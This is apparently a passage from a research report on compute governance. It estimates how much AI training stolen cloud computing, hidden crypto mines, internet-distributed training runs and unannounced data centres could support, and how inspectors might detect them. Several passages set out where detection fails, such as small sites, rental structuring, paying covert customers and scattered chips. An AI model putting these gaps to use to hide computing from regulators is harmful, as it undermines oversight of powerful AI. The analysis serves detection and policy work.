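Charles Parks, an Omaha man who promoted himself online as a cryptocurrency expert, obtained more than $3.5 million of computing from two large cloud providers between January and August 2021 without paying for it. He used it to mine almost $1 million of Ether, Litecoin and Monero. Agents arrested him in April 2024, and prosecutors charged him with wire fraud, money laundering and unlawful monetary transactions, according to *Nebraska Man Indicted for Multi-Million Dollar "Cryptojacking" Scheme* (2024). (Cryptojacking is mining on someone else's computers without permission.) Parks pleaded guilty to wire fraud that December. In August 2025 a federal judge in Brooklyn sentenced him to a year and a day in prison and ordered him to forfeit $500,000 and a Mercedes, according to *Crypto Influencer Sentenced to Prison for Multi-Million Dollar “Cryptojacking” Scheme*, a release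 from the US Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of New York. The judge left the amount of restitution to be decided later.

Parks registered accounts under several names, some with email addresses at companies he actually ran, such as MultiMillionaire LLC. He told one provider that he was building an online training business to serve 10,000 students at once, which would have explained heavy use, but neither the business nor the students existed. The providers still approved higher levels of service. SecurityWeek's *Cryptojacker Arrested, Charged for Defrauding Cloud Providers of $3.5 Million* reports that these included GPUs, the type of chip that AI developers also use. The indictment, as quoted by BleepingComputer journalist Toulas, alleges that Parks launched "tens of thousands" of GPU machines at one provider.

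Both providers noticed strange usage and growing unpaid balances, but Parks put off their questions. The indictment, as described in Reddick's *Nebraska man allegedly defrauded cloud providers of millions via cryptojacking*, alleges that Parks had five accounts at one company and persuaded it to defer his bills. Twice the company suspended an account for "nonpayment and fraudulent activity", and each time he was using a new one within a day. One provider lost $2.5 million and the other more than $969,000, according to DCD's *Nebraska man indicted for defrauding two cloud providers in cryptojacking scheme*. The guilty plea establishes the fraud but doesn't necessarily confirm every detail in the indictment.

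If the description of the suspensions is right, the company could recognise a bad account but not the same customer coming back. Megaspeed allegedly got around a refusal in a similar way, by buying through a Japanese company. But Parks's disguise was much easier to detect, and a customer check that linked his accounts might have stopped him much earlier.

### What $3.5 million of computing could train

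At $2.50 per chip-hour, $3.5 million would rent 1.4 million hours of H100 time. At the 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second assumed earlier, that is about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, or about 60% of the computation used to train DeepSeek-V3. Over the eight months of the scheme, it equals about 240 chips running continuously.

Parks could not have trained anything close to that size. The H100 was not yet on sale in 2021, and the same number of hours on A100s, Nvidia's best data-centre chip at the time, would have given only about 7 × 10^23 FLOP.

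Limited access to suitable machines would have reduced the figure further. Cloud providers set quotas on how many powerful machines a customer may rent, and customers have to request more. A miner can use thousands of unconnected machines in any location, but an AI developer needs a cluster of connected machines, which is scarce even for paying customers.

The losses were also spread across several accounts. If the five accounts that Reddick describes were at the provider that lost $2.5 million, each cost it $500,000 on average, which would buy enough H100 time for about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. Each suspension would have stopped a training run, and the developer would have had to get another cluster approved before continuing. A sudden large bill on a new account is also one of the easiest things for a provider to set an alarm for. Given all this, a fraud like Parks's would probably support a run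 of a few times 10^23 FLOP at most, and quite possibly much less.

That is small, but with better algorithms, a training run of that size may now be enough to match GPT-4. A criminal would have little reason to steal computing power for that, though, because open-weight models of about that quality are free.

### Hijacked accounts

Other criminals take over real customers' accounts. In early 2024, police in Ukraine arrested a 29-year-old man whom Europol, the EU's police agency, described as the likely mastermind of a large mining scheme. According to SecurityWeek, Ukrainian authorities alleged that he had hacked more than 1,500 accounts and created over a million virtual computers (shares of physical servers that behave like separate machines). Europol believed that he had mined more than $2 million of cryptocurrency.

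The scheme began in 2021 and had been running for at least a year when the cloud provider took its information about the hacked accounts to Europol in January 2023. Europol said in a statement, reposted by IEU Monitoring, that the account holders are left with the bills. Customers therefore have a good reason to notice, but a bill may arrive weeks after the computing was done, and a modest theft can be hard to spot in the accounts of a company that already spends heavily on cloud services.

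A smaller operation, which security researchers named AMBERSQUID, could cost its victims more than $10,000 a day, according to *AWS's Hidden Threat* (Brucato, 2024). At $2.50 per chip-hour, $10,000 a day would rent about 170 H100s. If the theft continued at that rate for 100 days, the total would be about 6 × 10^23 FLOP.

Converting money into FLOP can be very misleading for this kind of crime. In an article on the Ukrainian case, Toulas cites a 2022 estimate by the security company Sysdig that victims lose about $53 for each dollar mined. At that ratio, $2 million of mined cryptocurrency implies $106 million of stolen computing. That $106 million would buy 42 million H100 hours, or 6 × 10^25 FLOP, six times the EU's threshold.

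The thief almost certainly had nothing like that. Trend Micro's *Navigating the Landscape of Cloud-Based Cryptocurrency Mining*, an older report, found that criminal groups in the cloud mined mostly on ordinary processors, which is a poor way to mine for anyone who pays for the electricity, but the thieves don't. They rarely hijacked machines with GPUs. One core of an ordinary server processor can do perhaps 10^11 operations a second. If each of the million virtual computers had one core, and all of them ran at once at full speed, they would have matched the useful output of about 250 H100s. They would also have lacked the fast links needed to train one large model.

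The Parks and Ukrainian schemes both began in 2021, before the AI boom made GPUs so valuable. Thieves now have more reason to look for accounts that can rent GPUs, so the older pattern may not hold. A stolen account with an AI company would give a thief answers from a finished model but no chips to train another one, although the answers could serve as training data.

### Bitcoin mining in China after the ban

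Hidden mines offer a comparison on a much larger scale. Bitcoin miners now use specialised machines that only make guesses. The industry measures their speed, or hashrate, in exahashes per second (EH/s), and one exahash is 10^18 guesses. Most miners join a pool, which combines their work and shares the rewards.

China banned bitcoin mining in June 2021. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, which collected location data from mining pools, recorded almost no Chinese mining in July and August, but in September it recorded 30.47 EH/s, or 22.29% of the world total. The centre's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) puts China's share at 21.11% in January 2022, second only to that of the United States.

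The centre recognised that nobody could have built that much hidden capacity in a month. It thought many miners had probably never stopped, but had made their machines appear to be in other countries just after the ban, then stopped bothering as they grew more confident. The centre had seen similar errors in the figures for Germany and Ireland, which persistently showed shares of a few per cent although it knew of no mining industry in either country. The fall to zero was therefore partly a measurement error, and an inspector who relied on the summer's figures would have concluded that the ban had worked almost perfectly.

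The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance has not updated its bitcoin mining map since January 2022. Its later survey of mining companies collected no hashrate data from China, and its *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report* (2025) cites conflicting accounts of how much mining remains there. Only the pool can infer where a miner is, because others on the bitcoin network can see only the location of the pool's servers, which may be on another continent.

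More recent estimates come from Hashrate Index, a data service owned by the mining company Luxor. It combines pool data with sales of mining machines and the software they run (Hashrate Index, *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026*, 2026). It estimated that China had 14.1% of the world total, or about 145 EH/s, in the last quarter of 2025 (Hashrate Index, *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update*, 2025). By the third quarter of 2026, its estimate had fallen to 12.2%, or about 115 EH/s (Philpot, *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update*, 2026). Philpot attributes the decline over the past year to enforcement in Xinjiang, in western China. Mining had also become less profitable everywhere, and the whole network was shrinking.

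The bitcoin network was using about 190 terawatt-hours a year in December 2025, according to preliminary Cambridge research reported in The Energy Mag's *Bitcoin Power Use Jumps 38% with Greener Energy Mix* (2026). At the same efficiency, even the lower figure of 115 EH/s would draw roughly 2.3 gigawatts, more than twice the power of the computing equipment at the largest AI data centre and almost six times what a 100-day training run of 10^27 FLOP needs.

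If the estimate is even roughly right, a government with full access to its own grid has failed to eliminate gigawatts of forbidden computing over five years. It's unclear how much of this computing is hidden, because local officials may know about some of the mines and leave them alone. In that case, the figure reflects weak enforcement as much as successful concealment.

### How Malaysia finds illegal mines

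Malaysia has better records because its illegal miners steal electricity, and the national utility, Tenaga Nasional Berhad (TNB), tracks the losses. TNB identified 13,827 premises that had stolen power for mining between 2020 and August 2025, with losses of at least 4.57 billion ringgit (about $1.1 billion), according to The Block's *Malaysia uncovers $1 billion in power theft losses from illegal crypto mining* (2025).

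At an assumed price of 10 US cents per kilowatt-hour, that is 11 terawatt-hours, or an average of about 220 megawatts over the whole period. A 10^27 FLOP run would need less than twice as much power. But the average site, if it ran for one year before TNB found it, would have drawn only about 90 kilowatts, enough for 65 H100s. A 10^25 FLOP run lasting 100 days would need about 45 sites of that size, all working on the same job.

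The search for hidden mines in Malaysia combines electrical measurements with police work. The Vibes' *TNB reports RM4.57 billion loss from illegal electricity use in cryptocurrency mining* (2025) describes a pilot project to meter transformers at local substations. If more power leaves a substation than its customers' meters record, someone may be stealing it. Smart meters help TNB find tampering at individual addresses. Police also use drones to look for unexpected heat and handheld sensors to detect irregular power use, according to The Star's *Bitcoin miners hunted after stealing US$1bil of electricity from Malaysian grid* (2025). Neighbours sometimes report strange bird noises, which officers find are recordings played to cover the sound of the machines.

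These methods find many mines, but the problem continues. According to Bernama's *Bitcoin Mining Power Theft Costs Nation RM700 Mln A Year* (2026), a deputy energy minister put the losses at 700 million ringgit a year in May 2026. That is not much below the average for 2020 to 2025. Authorities in the state of Melaka found 85 cases in 2025, up from 30 the year before (Bernama's *Bitcoin Mining* (2026)). A state official took this as a sign of more mining, but better detection would also raise the count. The average loss per case was about 350,000 ringgit in both years, so mines don't seem to have grown any larger before they were caught in 2025 than in 2024.

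The transformer meters detect electricity that nobody has paid for, so they would not expose a secret AI developer who paid the bill. The utility would still know that the address used an unusual amount of power, but it would need another reason to investigate a paying customer.

### Why mining is easier to hide than training

Each mining machine makes its guesses independently and exchanges very little data with the pool, so ten thousand machines in ten thousand houses are about as useful as ten thousand in one building. Scattering a training run's chips, however, would slow it down. The hidden mines in China and Malaysia also belong to many operators. Each has to conceal only a few machines and need not know about the other operators, but a training run needs someone to organise the whole thing.

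Mining also copes well with interruptions. Ethan Vera, Luxor's chief operating officer, told Philpot that miners can "power down in an instant" when electricity is short, which AI sites can't yet do. According to The Energy Mag's article, which was written with the help of an AI agent, mining machines can run in basic buildings, while AI servers generally need better cooling and networks and a more reliable power supply. A mine loses income only while its power is out, but a training run has to stop and restart across the whole cluster, and its developer may have nothing of value until the run is nearly finished.

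Getting caught would also cost an AI developer more than an illegal miner. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's 2025 report prices a modern mining machine at $6,318, and its figures imply that one uses about 3.5 kilowatts, so the equipment costs about $1,800 per kilowatt. A server with eight H100s, at $280,000, costs about $25,000 per kilowatt. An illegal miner can afford to lose a few sites to the police each year, but an AI developer who lost a site with the same power supply would lose equipment worth about 14 times as much.

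Power use is a weaker clue to secret AI training than to secret cryptocurrency mining, because AI chips use much less electricity than mining machines of the same price. The chips for a 10^25 FLOP run would cost about $100 million and need 4 megawatts, whereas $100 million of mining machines would need about 55 megawatts.

### How far the known thefts fall short

The table compares the three cloud cases with two sizes of training run. It assumes all the stolen computing ran on H100s in one cluster, which greatly overstates its usefulness for training. The second row uses the estimate of 250 H100s for the million virtual computers.

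| Case | H100 hours | Share of a 10^25 FLOP run | Share of a 10^27 FLOP run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parks, whole scheme | 1.4 million | 20% | 0.2% |
| Ukrainian suspect, 100 days | 0.6 million | 9% | 0.09% |
| AMBERSQUID, 100 days | 0.4 million | 6% | 0.06% |

At $2.50 per chip-hour, a criminal would have to steal about $17 million of computing for a training run of 10^25 FLOP, which is five times what Parks took. A run of 10^27 FLOP would require stealing $1.7 billion of computing.

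Larger thefts may have happened without becoming public. Companies have reasons to keep quiet about a break-in, and prosecutors took more than two and a half years after the end of Parks's scheme to announce charges. An unreported theft of $17 million is conceivable, so the known cases can't rule out a stolen run at the lower end of the mid-sized range. But no provider could overlook a theft of $1.7 billion or easily leave the loss out of its accounts.

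An insider who misused a large cluster could avoid several of the obstacles that Parks faced. The chips would already be connected, and the owner would already be paying for them. A 100-day run of 10^25 FLOP would need 2,900 H100s, which is 1% of a cluster of 290,000, although other users might still notice that those chips were unavailable.

Incident reports are also poor evidence about covert customers who pay their bills. Unpaid balances exposed Parks, and hijacked accounts leave their owners with unexpected charges. A criminal group with a few million dollars and a convincing front company could rent the chips for a small training run without leaving either sign.

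## Experiments in training over the internet instead of in one data centre

Most smuggled chips seem to be held in small groups, and no known thief has had thousands of fast chips in one place. How much these scattered chips matter depends on how well distributed training works, in which chips at several sites train one model. Since 2024 a few companies have trained models this way over ordinary internet connections. These companies worked in public and weren't trying to evade regulators, but their results are the best evidence on what dispersed chips can do.

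### Why the chips are normally close together

Developers usually put a copy of the model on each group of chips and give each copy a different share of the training data. Each copy calculates how its data should change the weights. The copies then exchange these proposed changes, called gradients, and all apply the average before they process more data. Without this exchange, the copies would become different models. Each copy therefore has to send and receive about one number per parameter at every step, and all of them have to wait for the slowest.

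Engineers design data centres around this traffic. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, put connection speeds at hundreds of gigabytes a second inside a server and tens between servers. A typical home connection uploads 60 megabits (7.5 megabytes) a second, which is thousands of times slower.

Epoch AI calculated how long DeepSeek-V3's training would take over such connections without any special techniques. The model's 14.8 trillion training tokens, in batches of 63 million, require about 235,000 updates. For each one, a site has to send and receive 32 bits for each of the 671 billion parameters, which takes about eight days at 60 megabits a second. The whole run would take about 5,000 years. (Each update covers all the parameters, not only the active ones.)

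Because the copies wait for each other, one broken chip can also stop the whole run. Avraham and colleagues cite Meta's training of Llama 3.1-405B on 16,384 H100s, which had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Meta controlled its machines and could restart the run from a saved checkpoint. A developer who depends on other people's machines has to expect many more interruptions.

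### Fewer and smaller exchanges

The main technique for reducing the traffic is DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training, which Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. A later Google paper, *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), sets out the procedure. Every site starts with the same weights and trains alone for H steps. It then subtracts its new weights from the starting weights, and the sites average the differences:

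Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ_start − θ_m)

Here M is the number of sites and θ_m is the weights at site m. A second optimiser treats Δ as a gradient and uses it to update the shared weights, from which all the sites start the next round. This optimiser has momentum, meaning each update continues partly in the direction of earlier ones. Douillard's team found that this method produced much better models than simply averaging the weights.

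The sites now communicate once every H steps instead of at every step. According to Epoch AI, quality fell only a little in the original experiments with H as high as 500. Communicating 500 times less often would reduce the 5,000 years to about ten.

Developers can also shrink each update. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) used a method called SparseLoCo, which sends only the 64 largest of every 4,096 values. Each value sent takes 2 bits, plus 12 bits to record its position, so every 4,096 values take 896 bits instead of 131,072, a 146-fold reduction. Each site keeps what it didn't send and adds most of it to its next update, so small changes that persist are eventually sent.

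Together, the two savings would in theory cut the 5,000 years of communication to about four weeks, but nobody has trained a model of that size with both techniques taken that far. Lidin and colleagues synchronised every 30 steps, not every 500. A further refinement, Streaming DiLoCo, sends the model in pieces at staggered times while the chips keep computing, so they spend less time waiting.

When each site trains alone for longer, the same amount of computation produces a somewhat worse model, because the sites change the weights in different directions. This effect grows with the number of sites. Epoch AI reports that going from one site to eight is equivalent to dividing the training compute by 1.5. If this trend continued to 10,000 sites, the developer would need about six times as much compute as in a single data centre, though that estimate extrapolates far beyond the eight sites on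 which the trend was measured.

DiLoCo also requires every site to hold a full copy of the model, which rules out most personal computers. In the alternative, pipeline parallelism, each participant holds only a few of the model's layers and passes intermediate results to the next participant. A single graphics card can then help train a model far too large to fit on it. The participants have to communicate constantly, but communication takes up a smaller share of the time as models grow, because doubling the width of the layers doubles the data sent and roughly quadruples the computation.

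### What the experiments achieved

INTELLECT-1, the 10-billion-parameter model that Prime Intellect trained in 2024, used only DiLoCo and updates compressed to 8 bits per value. Prime Intellect approved each participant. At its largest, the network had 112 H100s across 14 sites. The chips trained for about 38 minutes at a time and then took about eight minutes to synchronise, so they were computing 82% of the time.

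The INTELLECT-1 run used 6 × 10^22 FLOP and produced a weak model. Lidin and colleagues found that it scored 32.7% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing would score 25%. The model was probably weak mostly because the run was small. Epoch AI rates it about as capable as a conventionally trained model from the same period with similar compute.

For INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect distributed the reinforcement learning stage rather than pretraining. More than 800 nodes generated attempts at problems to improve QwQ-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model that another developer had already pretrained. Each node could keep working with a version of the model that was a few updates old, so slow connections did little harm.

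The largest completed run of this kind produced Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters that Covenant AI announced in March 2026. Covenant AI coordinates and pays participants through a blockchain. Rahman estimates that training the model on 1.1 trillion tokens took 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. At least 70 participants contributed, but an average of only 16.9 took part in each round. Each participant was expected to have at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, so a typical round used about 135 B200s, equivalent to some 340 H100s.

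The participants spent 70 seconds communicating after every 20 minutes of training, so their chips were computing 94.5% of the time. Lidin and colleagues give this figure for connections with download speeds of up to 500 megabits a second and upload speeds of up to 110. But at that upload speed, sending one compressed update of about 2 gigabytes would take well over two minutes, so the actual connections were probably faster.

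Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, slightly above the 65.6% scored by Meta's Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model trained on almost twice as many tokens. The two models were trained on different data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of distributed training, but it suggests that distributed training did not ruin the model's performance. The newsletter *ImportAI 449* (2026) described Covenant-72B as a model that would have pleased users in 2023 or 2024.

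More compute did not always give a better model. The research group Nous trained Consilience, a distributed model with 40 billion parameters, on 1.2 trillion tokens. By the 6ND formula, that is about 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP, almost five times as much as INTELLECT-1. Yet the version that Lidin and colleagues tested scored 24.2% on MMLU, no better than guessing. The data and the training recipe could explain the low score as easily as the slow connections.

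### Runs since the spring of 2026

No larger completed run had become public by early December 2026, although some newer projects sound larger. In April, BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) described plans to train a model with over ten times as many parameters as Covenant-72B on the same network. The network's next published model was much smaller, at 8.6 billion parameters. Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* describes the 70-day contest that produced it between June and August. Participants separately trained improved versions of the current best model, and a version that beat it in a statistical test replaced it.

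Teutonic-I reportedly scored 75.3% on MMLU, more than Covenant-72B, despite having about an eighth as many parameters. Its developers have not documented whether test questions leaked into the training data, or published the total compute, much of which went into versions that lost the contest. The contest avoids the communication problem because participants exchange only finished files, but each needs enough chips to improve the whole model alone, which is very different from pooling thousands of chips for one run.

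Orion-100B has more parameters than Covenant-72B, but its training run was far smaller. Cruz reports in *Orion-100B* that the company Macrocosmos trained it on 1.1 billion tokens for about two days, then stopped because of the cost. The run took about 7 × 10^20 FLOP by the 6ND formula, roughly 1/700 of Covenant-72B's total. It used 48 A100s at five data centres in the United States and trained at about 65% of the speed of chips in one place, not counting pauses to synchronise. The test shows that a pipeline of that size can run, but two days of training gives little evidence of whether it would produce a good model.

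In a more complete test, Pluralis Research trained Pluralis-8B, an 8.6-billion-parameter model, on 500 billion tokens from May 14 to June 23, 2026. Most of the machines had consumer graphics cards. Contributors supplied 330 machines over the 40 days, with about 60 connected at any time. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times without stopping the run. For a given chip capacity, the network processed 63% as many tokens as a conventional H100 cluster.

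Pluralis still provided much of the system. It used 44 machines of its own to run the first and last stages of the pipeline and a share of every stage in between. Contributors needed a download speed of at least 200 megabits a second and a graphics card with at least 24 gigabytes of memory, which many households don't have.

| Run | Parameters | Training tokens | FLOP | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
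| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | Up to 14 sites at once |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | At least 70, about 17 per round |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 3.1 × 10^22 | 330 contributors' machines, about 60 at once |
| Orion-100B | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 7 × 10^20 | One company, 48 chips |

A European project may have planned a larger training run. The slides for *boom scaling laws workshop 2025* (2025) propose training a 14-billion-parameter model on 11 trillion tokens at three or more public institutions. That would take about 9 × 10^23 FLOP, nearly twice as much as Covenant-72B. In August 2025 the team was still testing DiLoCo, and it does not seem to have announced a finished run.

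All of these runs are small compared with the thresholds in the laws discussed earlier. Covenant-72B used about a twentieth of the compute at which the EU's rules for the largest models begin to apply. Renting H100s in a single data centre to do a run the size of Covenant-72B's would cost around $1 million.

### Large companies with several data centres

Large developers study the same techniques for other reasons. One is that a single site may not have enough electricity for the biggest runs. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* examines a 10-gigawatt run spread over linked data centres. Another reason is chip failure, the main subject of Google's recent work. In Google's simulation of 2.4 million chips, a single group that adapted to failures spent 40% of its time on useful work. Dividing the same chips into 16 groups that didn't wait for each other raised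 this to 86%.

According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), Google has also used the method to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions, over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits a second, and the model did as well on standard tests as one trained in a single data centre. A company with a few large sites has an easier task than a network of volunteers because it has fewer copies of the model to synchronise, faster connections and staff at each site. Because the technique is commercially useful, it will probably keep improving even if nobody tries to use it secretly.

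### Epoch AI's forecast

In December 2025, Epoch AI examined how far training over the internet could grow. It found that the largest distributed training runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, while frontier runs were growing fivefold a year. The distributed runs were still about 1,000 times smaller than Grok 4's training run. If both trends continued, the gap would shrink by a factor of four each year, and Epoch AI estimated that it would close in five and a half years, around the middle of 2031.

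Epoch AI doesn't think slow connections will prevent larger training runs over the internet. INTELLECT-1 used only two fairly simple techniques to reduce communication, and stronger compression could in theory have allowed a model eight times larger. Developers normally increase the training data in proportion to the model, so training it would take 64 times as much computation, or almost 4 × 10^24 FLOP. The Covenant-72B run has since achieved part of this improvement in practice.

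Epoch AI's main doubt is whether such networks could gather enough chips. In late 2025 Covenant AI's network, the largest then active, did about 9 × 10^17 useful operations a second, about 300 times fewer than a frontier data centre. To judge how much larger a network might become, Epoch AI looked at two earlier projects that pooled many people's computers.

Folding@home uses volunteers' computers to simulate how proteins move. At its peak it reached 2.43 × 10^18 operations a second, which over 100 days would total about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, the amount used to train GPT-4. This comparison probably overstates what distributed training could achieve, because Folding@home can give volunteers separate pieces of work that need little communication.

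The bitcoin network suggests a higher limit because miners earn money. Epoch AI values their equipment at about $30 billion, enough to build a gigawatt AI data centre that could support a training run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP. Mining machines can't train AI models, so the comparison only shows how much investment a network with many owners can attract. A training network would have to reward participants just as reliably, but a trained model is much harder to sell than bitcoin.

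From these two cases, Epoch AI concludes that distributed runs could become 50 to 5,000 times larger, and that their rapid growth could last another three to six years. That duration seems too long, because at 20-fold a year even a 5,000-fold increase would take less than three years. At that rate, distributed runs would reach the limit set by the bitcoin comparison, about 3 × 10^27 FLOP, in 2028. Frontier runs would already have passed 10^28 FLOP in 2027 if they grew fivefold a year from Grok 4's size. This strengthens Epoch AI's conclusion that distributed runs are unlikely to catch up this decade. Frontier companies also have little reason to train over the public internet, since they can afford to build more efficient data centres.

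Growth has probably been slower than the trend since the forecast. Epoch AI put the largest runs of 2025 at up to 6 × 10^23 FLOP, so a 20-fold increase would have produced a run of about 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2026. Covenant-72B, the largest internet-trained model known to have been completed, used about 20 times less. There are few such runs, so one large project could restore the trend. But if frontier runs have reached roughly 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP, as the frontier trend suggests, the gap between them and the largest internet run has widened from about 1,000-fold to about 5,000-fold.

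Distributed runs can matter for regulation without reaching the frontier, because the legal thresholds are fixed and much lower. Rahman concludes from a computer model that training on dispersed hardware could exceed the current thresholds, but would cost more than using a single cluster. The model extrapolates far beyond the scales that anyone has tested.

### Why a secret run would be harder

These experiments tested whether distributed training works, but not whether anyone could do it unnoticed. The developers advertised for participants and nobody was trying to find the machines, so the results can't be used to estimate how likely an inspector would be to discover a secret run.

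These experiments also produced many records. Pluralis required every machine to authenticate itself, logged when each one was present and showed the run's progress on a public dashboard. It counted 612 applicants by their internet addresses and admitted 208 of them. Researchers could later count Covenant AI's participants from its blockchain. Templar's *checkpoint one* describes "validators" that monitor the quality of contributions and assign rewards. A covert developer could leave out the dashboard and the public ledger, but would still need some way to stop faulty or malicious machines from spoiling the model.

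The bigger difficulty is recruitment. Epoch AI's forecast assumes that a network can attract chips from many owners, which requires publicity. A secret project can't openly ask strangers for help, and any volunteer who learned its purpose could report it. It would have to supply nearly all the chips itself, so the size a public network might reach is a poor guide to the size of a secret one.

Spreading the chips out also increases the number a developer has to obtain. If a network were 63% as efficient as a single cluster, as Pluralis-8B was, a 100-day run of 10^25 FLOP would need about 4,600 H100s instead of 2,900. Chips at scattered sites come from the same manufacturers and resellers as chips in one building, so a registry that tracked each chip's owner could still expose the purchase. Renting the chips in small lots would avoid a purchase, but it would be a form of compute structuring,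 which cloud providers might detect by other means. Each extra site adds a landlord, an electricity account and someone to repair the machines, though any one site would attract less attention than a large data centre.

A criminal group would gain little from training over the internet at the sizes developers have demonstrated, because renting the chips in one place would avoid most of the engineering. A company that already had several data centres would lose less efficiency by training across them, but it would still have to explain what each one was doing.

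States could gain more, depending on whom they were hiding from. Distributed training could in principle combine some of China's smuggled chips, but at present the Chinese government could move them into one building instead, because no inspector has the right to look inside. Distributed training would become much more useful to a state under a treaty that let inspectors visit large data centres but not small ones.

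## Studies of detecting hidden data centres and tracking chips

An inspector searching for a secret training run can look for the building or for the chips inside it. Satellite images show a lot about a large data centre once an analyst knows where it is, but they are much less useful for finding an unannounced one. This is one reason some researchers would rather track the chips.

### What a large site exposes

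A data centre turns almost all of its electricity into heat. A site that draws 400 megawatts (MW), enough for a 100-day training run of 10^27 FLOP, therefore needs equipment to bring in that power and to remove nearly as much heat. Much of this equipment stands outdoors.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* explains how an analyst recognises the parts of a data centre from above. The data hall is usually the largest building in the area and has a flat, pale roof. A warehouse can look similar, but it has only trucks and loading bays around its edges. Cooling towers stand in blocks with large round fans on top, and backup diesel generators are long boxes in neat rows beside the hall. A substation, which changes the voltage of the incoming power, is typically an open concrete yard with steel frames and transformers, though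 in hot countries the operator may put it indoors. An analyst can identify these features if each pixel covers no more than 50 centimetres of ground.

A 400 MW site full of H100s would also hold about 36,000 eight-chip servers, which workers would have to deliver, install and repair. Satellites can photograph the trucks and the staff car park, but a full car park is evidence only that people are working there.

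### Measuring a site that is already known

In October 2024 the company Khazna announced a 100 MW data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, and said that work had begun. A satellite image from the day before confirmed this, showing the outline of the site and disturbed ground. In April 2025 Khazna said that the steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month showed that the foundations were unfinished. The frame was nearing completion only in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but outsiders could still follow the project better from the images than from the press releases.

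The Federation's study also examines Colossus, xAI's older data centre in Memphis. The local electricity company had published a satellite image with labels on two substations, one of 8 MW and one planned for 150 MW. A later image shows another substation yard about as large as the 150 MW one, so the study infers that it can supply a similar amount. This agrees with the electricity company's statement that xAI had asked for a further 150 MW, for a total of 300 MW. The inference works only because the company had already labelled a similar yard. A substation's size also shows only how much power a site could draw, which may be more than it uses.

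Epoch AI uses a more general method, in which analysts count the cooling units and calculate how much heat they could remove. For Colossus, the analysts estimated roughly 200 to 500 MW, a range that includes the published 300 MW. They can't see how fast the fans turn, and some of Amazon's buildings may show no clear cooling equipment. Epoch AI therefore also uses permits and company statements, which probably helps explain why it estimates its overall error at a factor of 1.4 in most cases.

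Colossus reportedly holds 200,000 chips, so 300 MW works out at 1.5 kilowatts per chip, close to the 1.4 assumed earlier. At that rate, the cooling estimate of 200 to 500 MW would be enough power for 130,000 to 330,000 chips. If they were all H100s, a run of 10^27 FLOP would take them about three to seven months. An inspector could therefore be confident that the site was large enough for a frontier run, but could not use the estimate to enforce a limit of, say, 200,000 chips.

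Aerial photographs have also exposed a permit breach in Memphis. According to the Federation's study, xAI had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, but photographs from a chartered plane showed 35 in the spring of 2025. After public complaints, xAI began to remove the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October showed 12. Counting turbines is easier than estimating the number of chips, because turbines stand in the open and the count can be compared with the number permitted.

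### Finding a site that nobody has announced

In both case studies, the analyst started with an address. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that satellite images are enough to find even a very large data centre from scratch, because the buildings can look too ordinary. This qualifies Rahman's view that nobody can hide a frontier-scale site. Such a site will appear in the images, but somebody still has to pick it out from thousands of other industrial buildings and work out what it is for. An image of Ajman from May 2024, five months before the announcement, shows two fenced construction yards and some storage units, but nothing that points to a data centre.

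Searching is also expensive. Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. At the lowest price, photographing the whole country once would cost about $5 million for Malaysia and over $140 million for China, and the cheapest images may not be sharp enough to show cooling fans. The European Space Agency publishes free images, but each pixel is ten metres across. Governments with their own satellites don't pay these prices, though they still need analysts to examine the images. According to the study, automatic detection of data centres is mostly an idea for now.

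Thermal cameras might narrow the search. In March 2026 the company SatVu launched a satellite that can map heat at a resolution of 3.5 metres. According to the study, that should be sharp enough to show hot roofs and cooling equipment. Heat would also show whether a finished building was running, which ordinary images rarely do. The study did not test thermal imaging, and steelworks and other factories also give off heat.

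A list of known data centres can't show how many are missing from it. To measure that, researchers would need a complete record of the data centres in one region, and would have to ask analysts who hadn't seen it to find the sites. Repeating the exercise every few months would also show how long detection takes. Most data centres take 18 to 30 months to go from concept to operation. For a large new building, construction alone could give analysts a year or more to notice it before any training began.

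The table compares three sizes of site. The floor areas are based on Khazna's plan for 100 MW on 100,000 square metres in Ajman, though a denser design would need less space. The power supply is compared with the substations at Colossus.

| Site | Run it could finish in 100 days | Servers with eight H100s | Floor area | Power supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 MW | 10^25 FLOP | 360 | 4,000 m² | Half of an 8 MW substation |
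| 40 MW | 10^26 FLOP | 3,600 | 40,000 m² | A quarter of a 150 MW substation |
| 400 MW | 10^27 FLOP | 36,000 | 400,000 m² | Nearly three 150 MW substations |

A 4 MW site is about the size of a large supermarket and could occupy part of an existing building, so satellites are unlikely to reveal it. The electricity company would see the load, but many factories use as much. A 40 MW site needs a large building and a substantial grid connection, which leave records with planners and the electricity company, but it is smaller than the sites the Federation studied, which start at 50 to 100 MW. Only the 400 MW site would be easy to spot from space.

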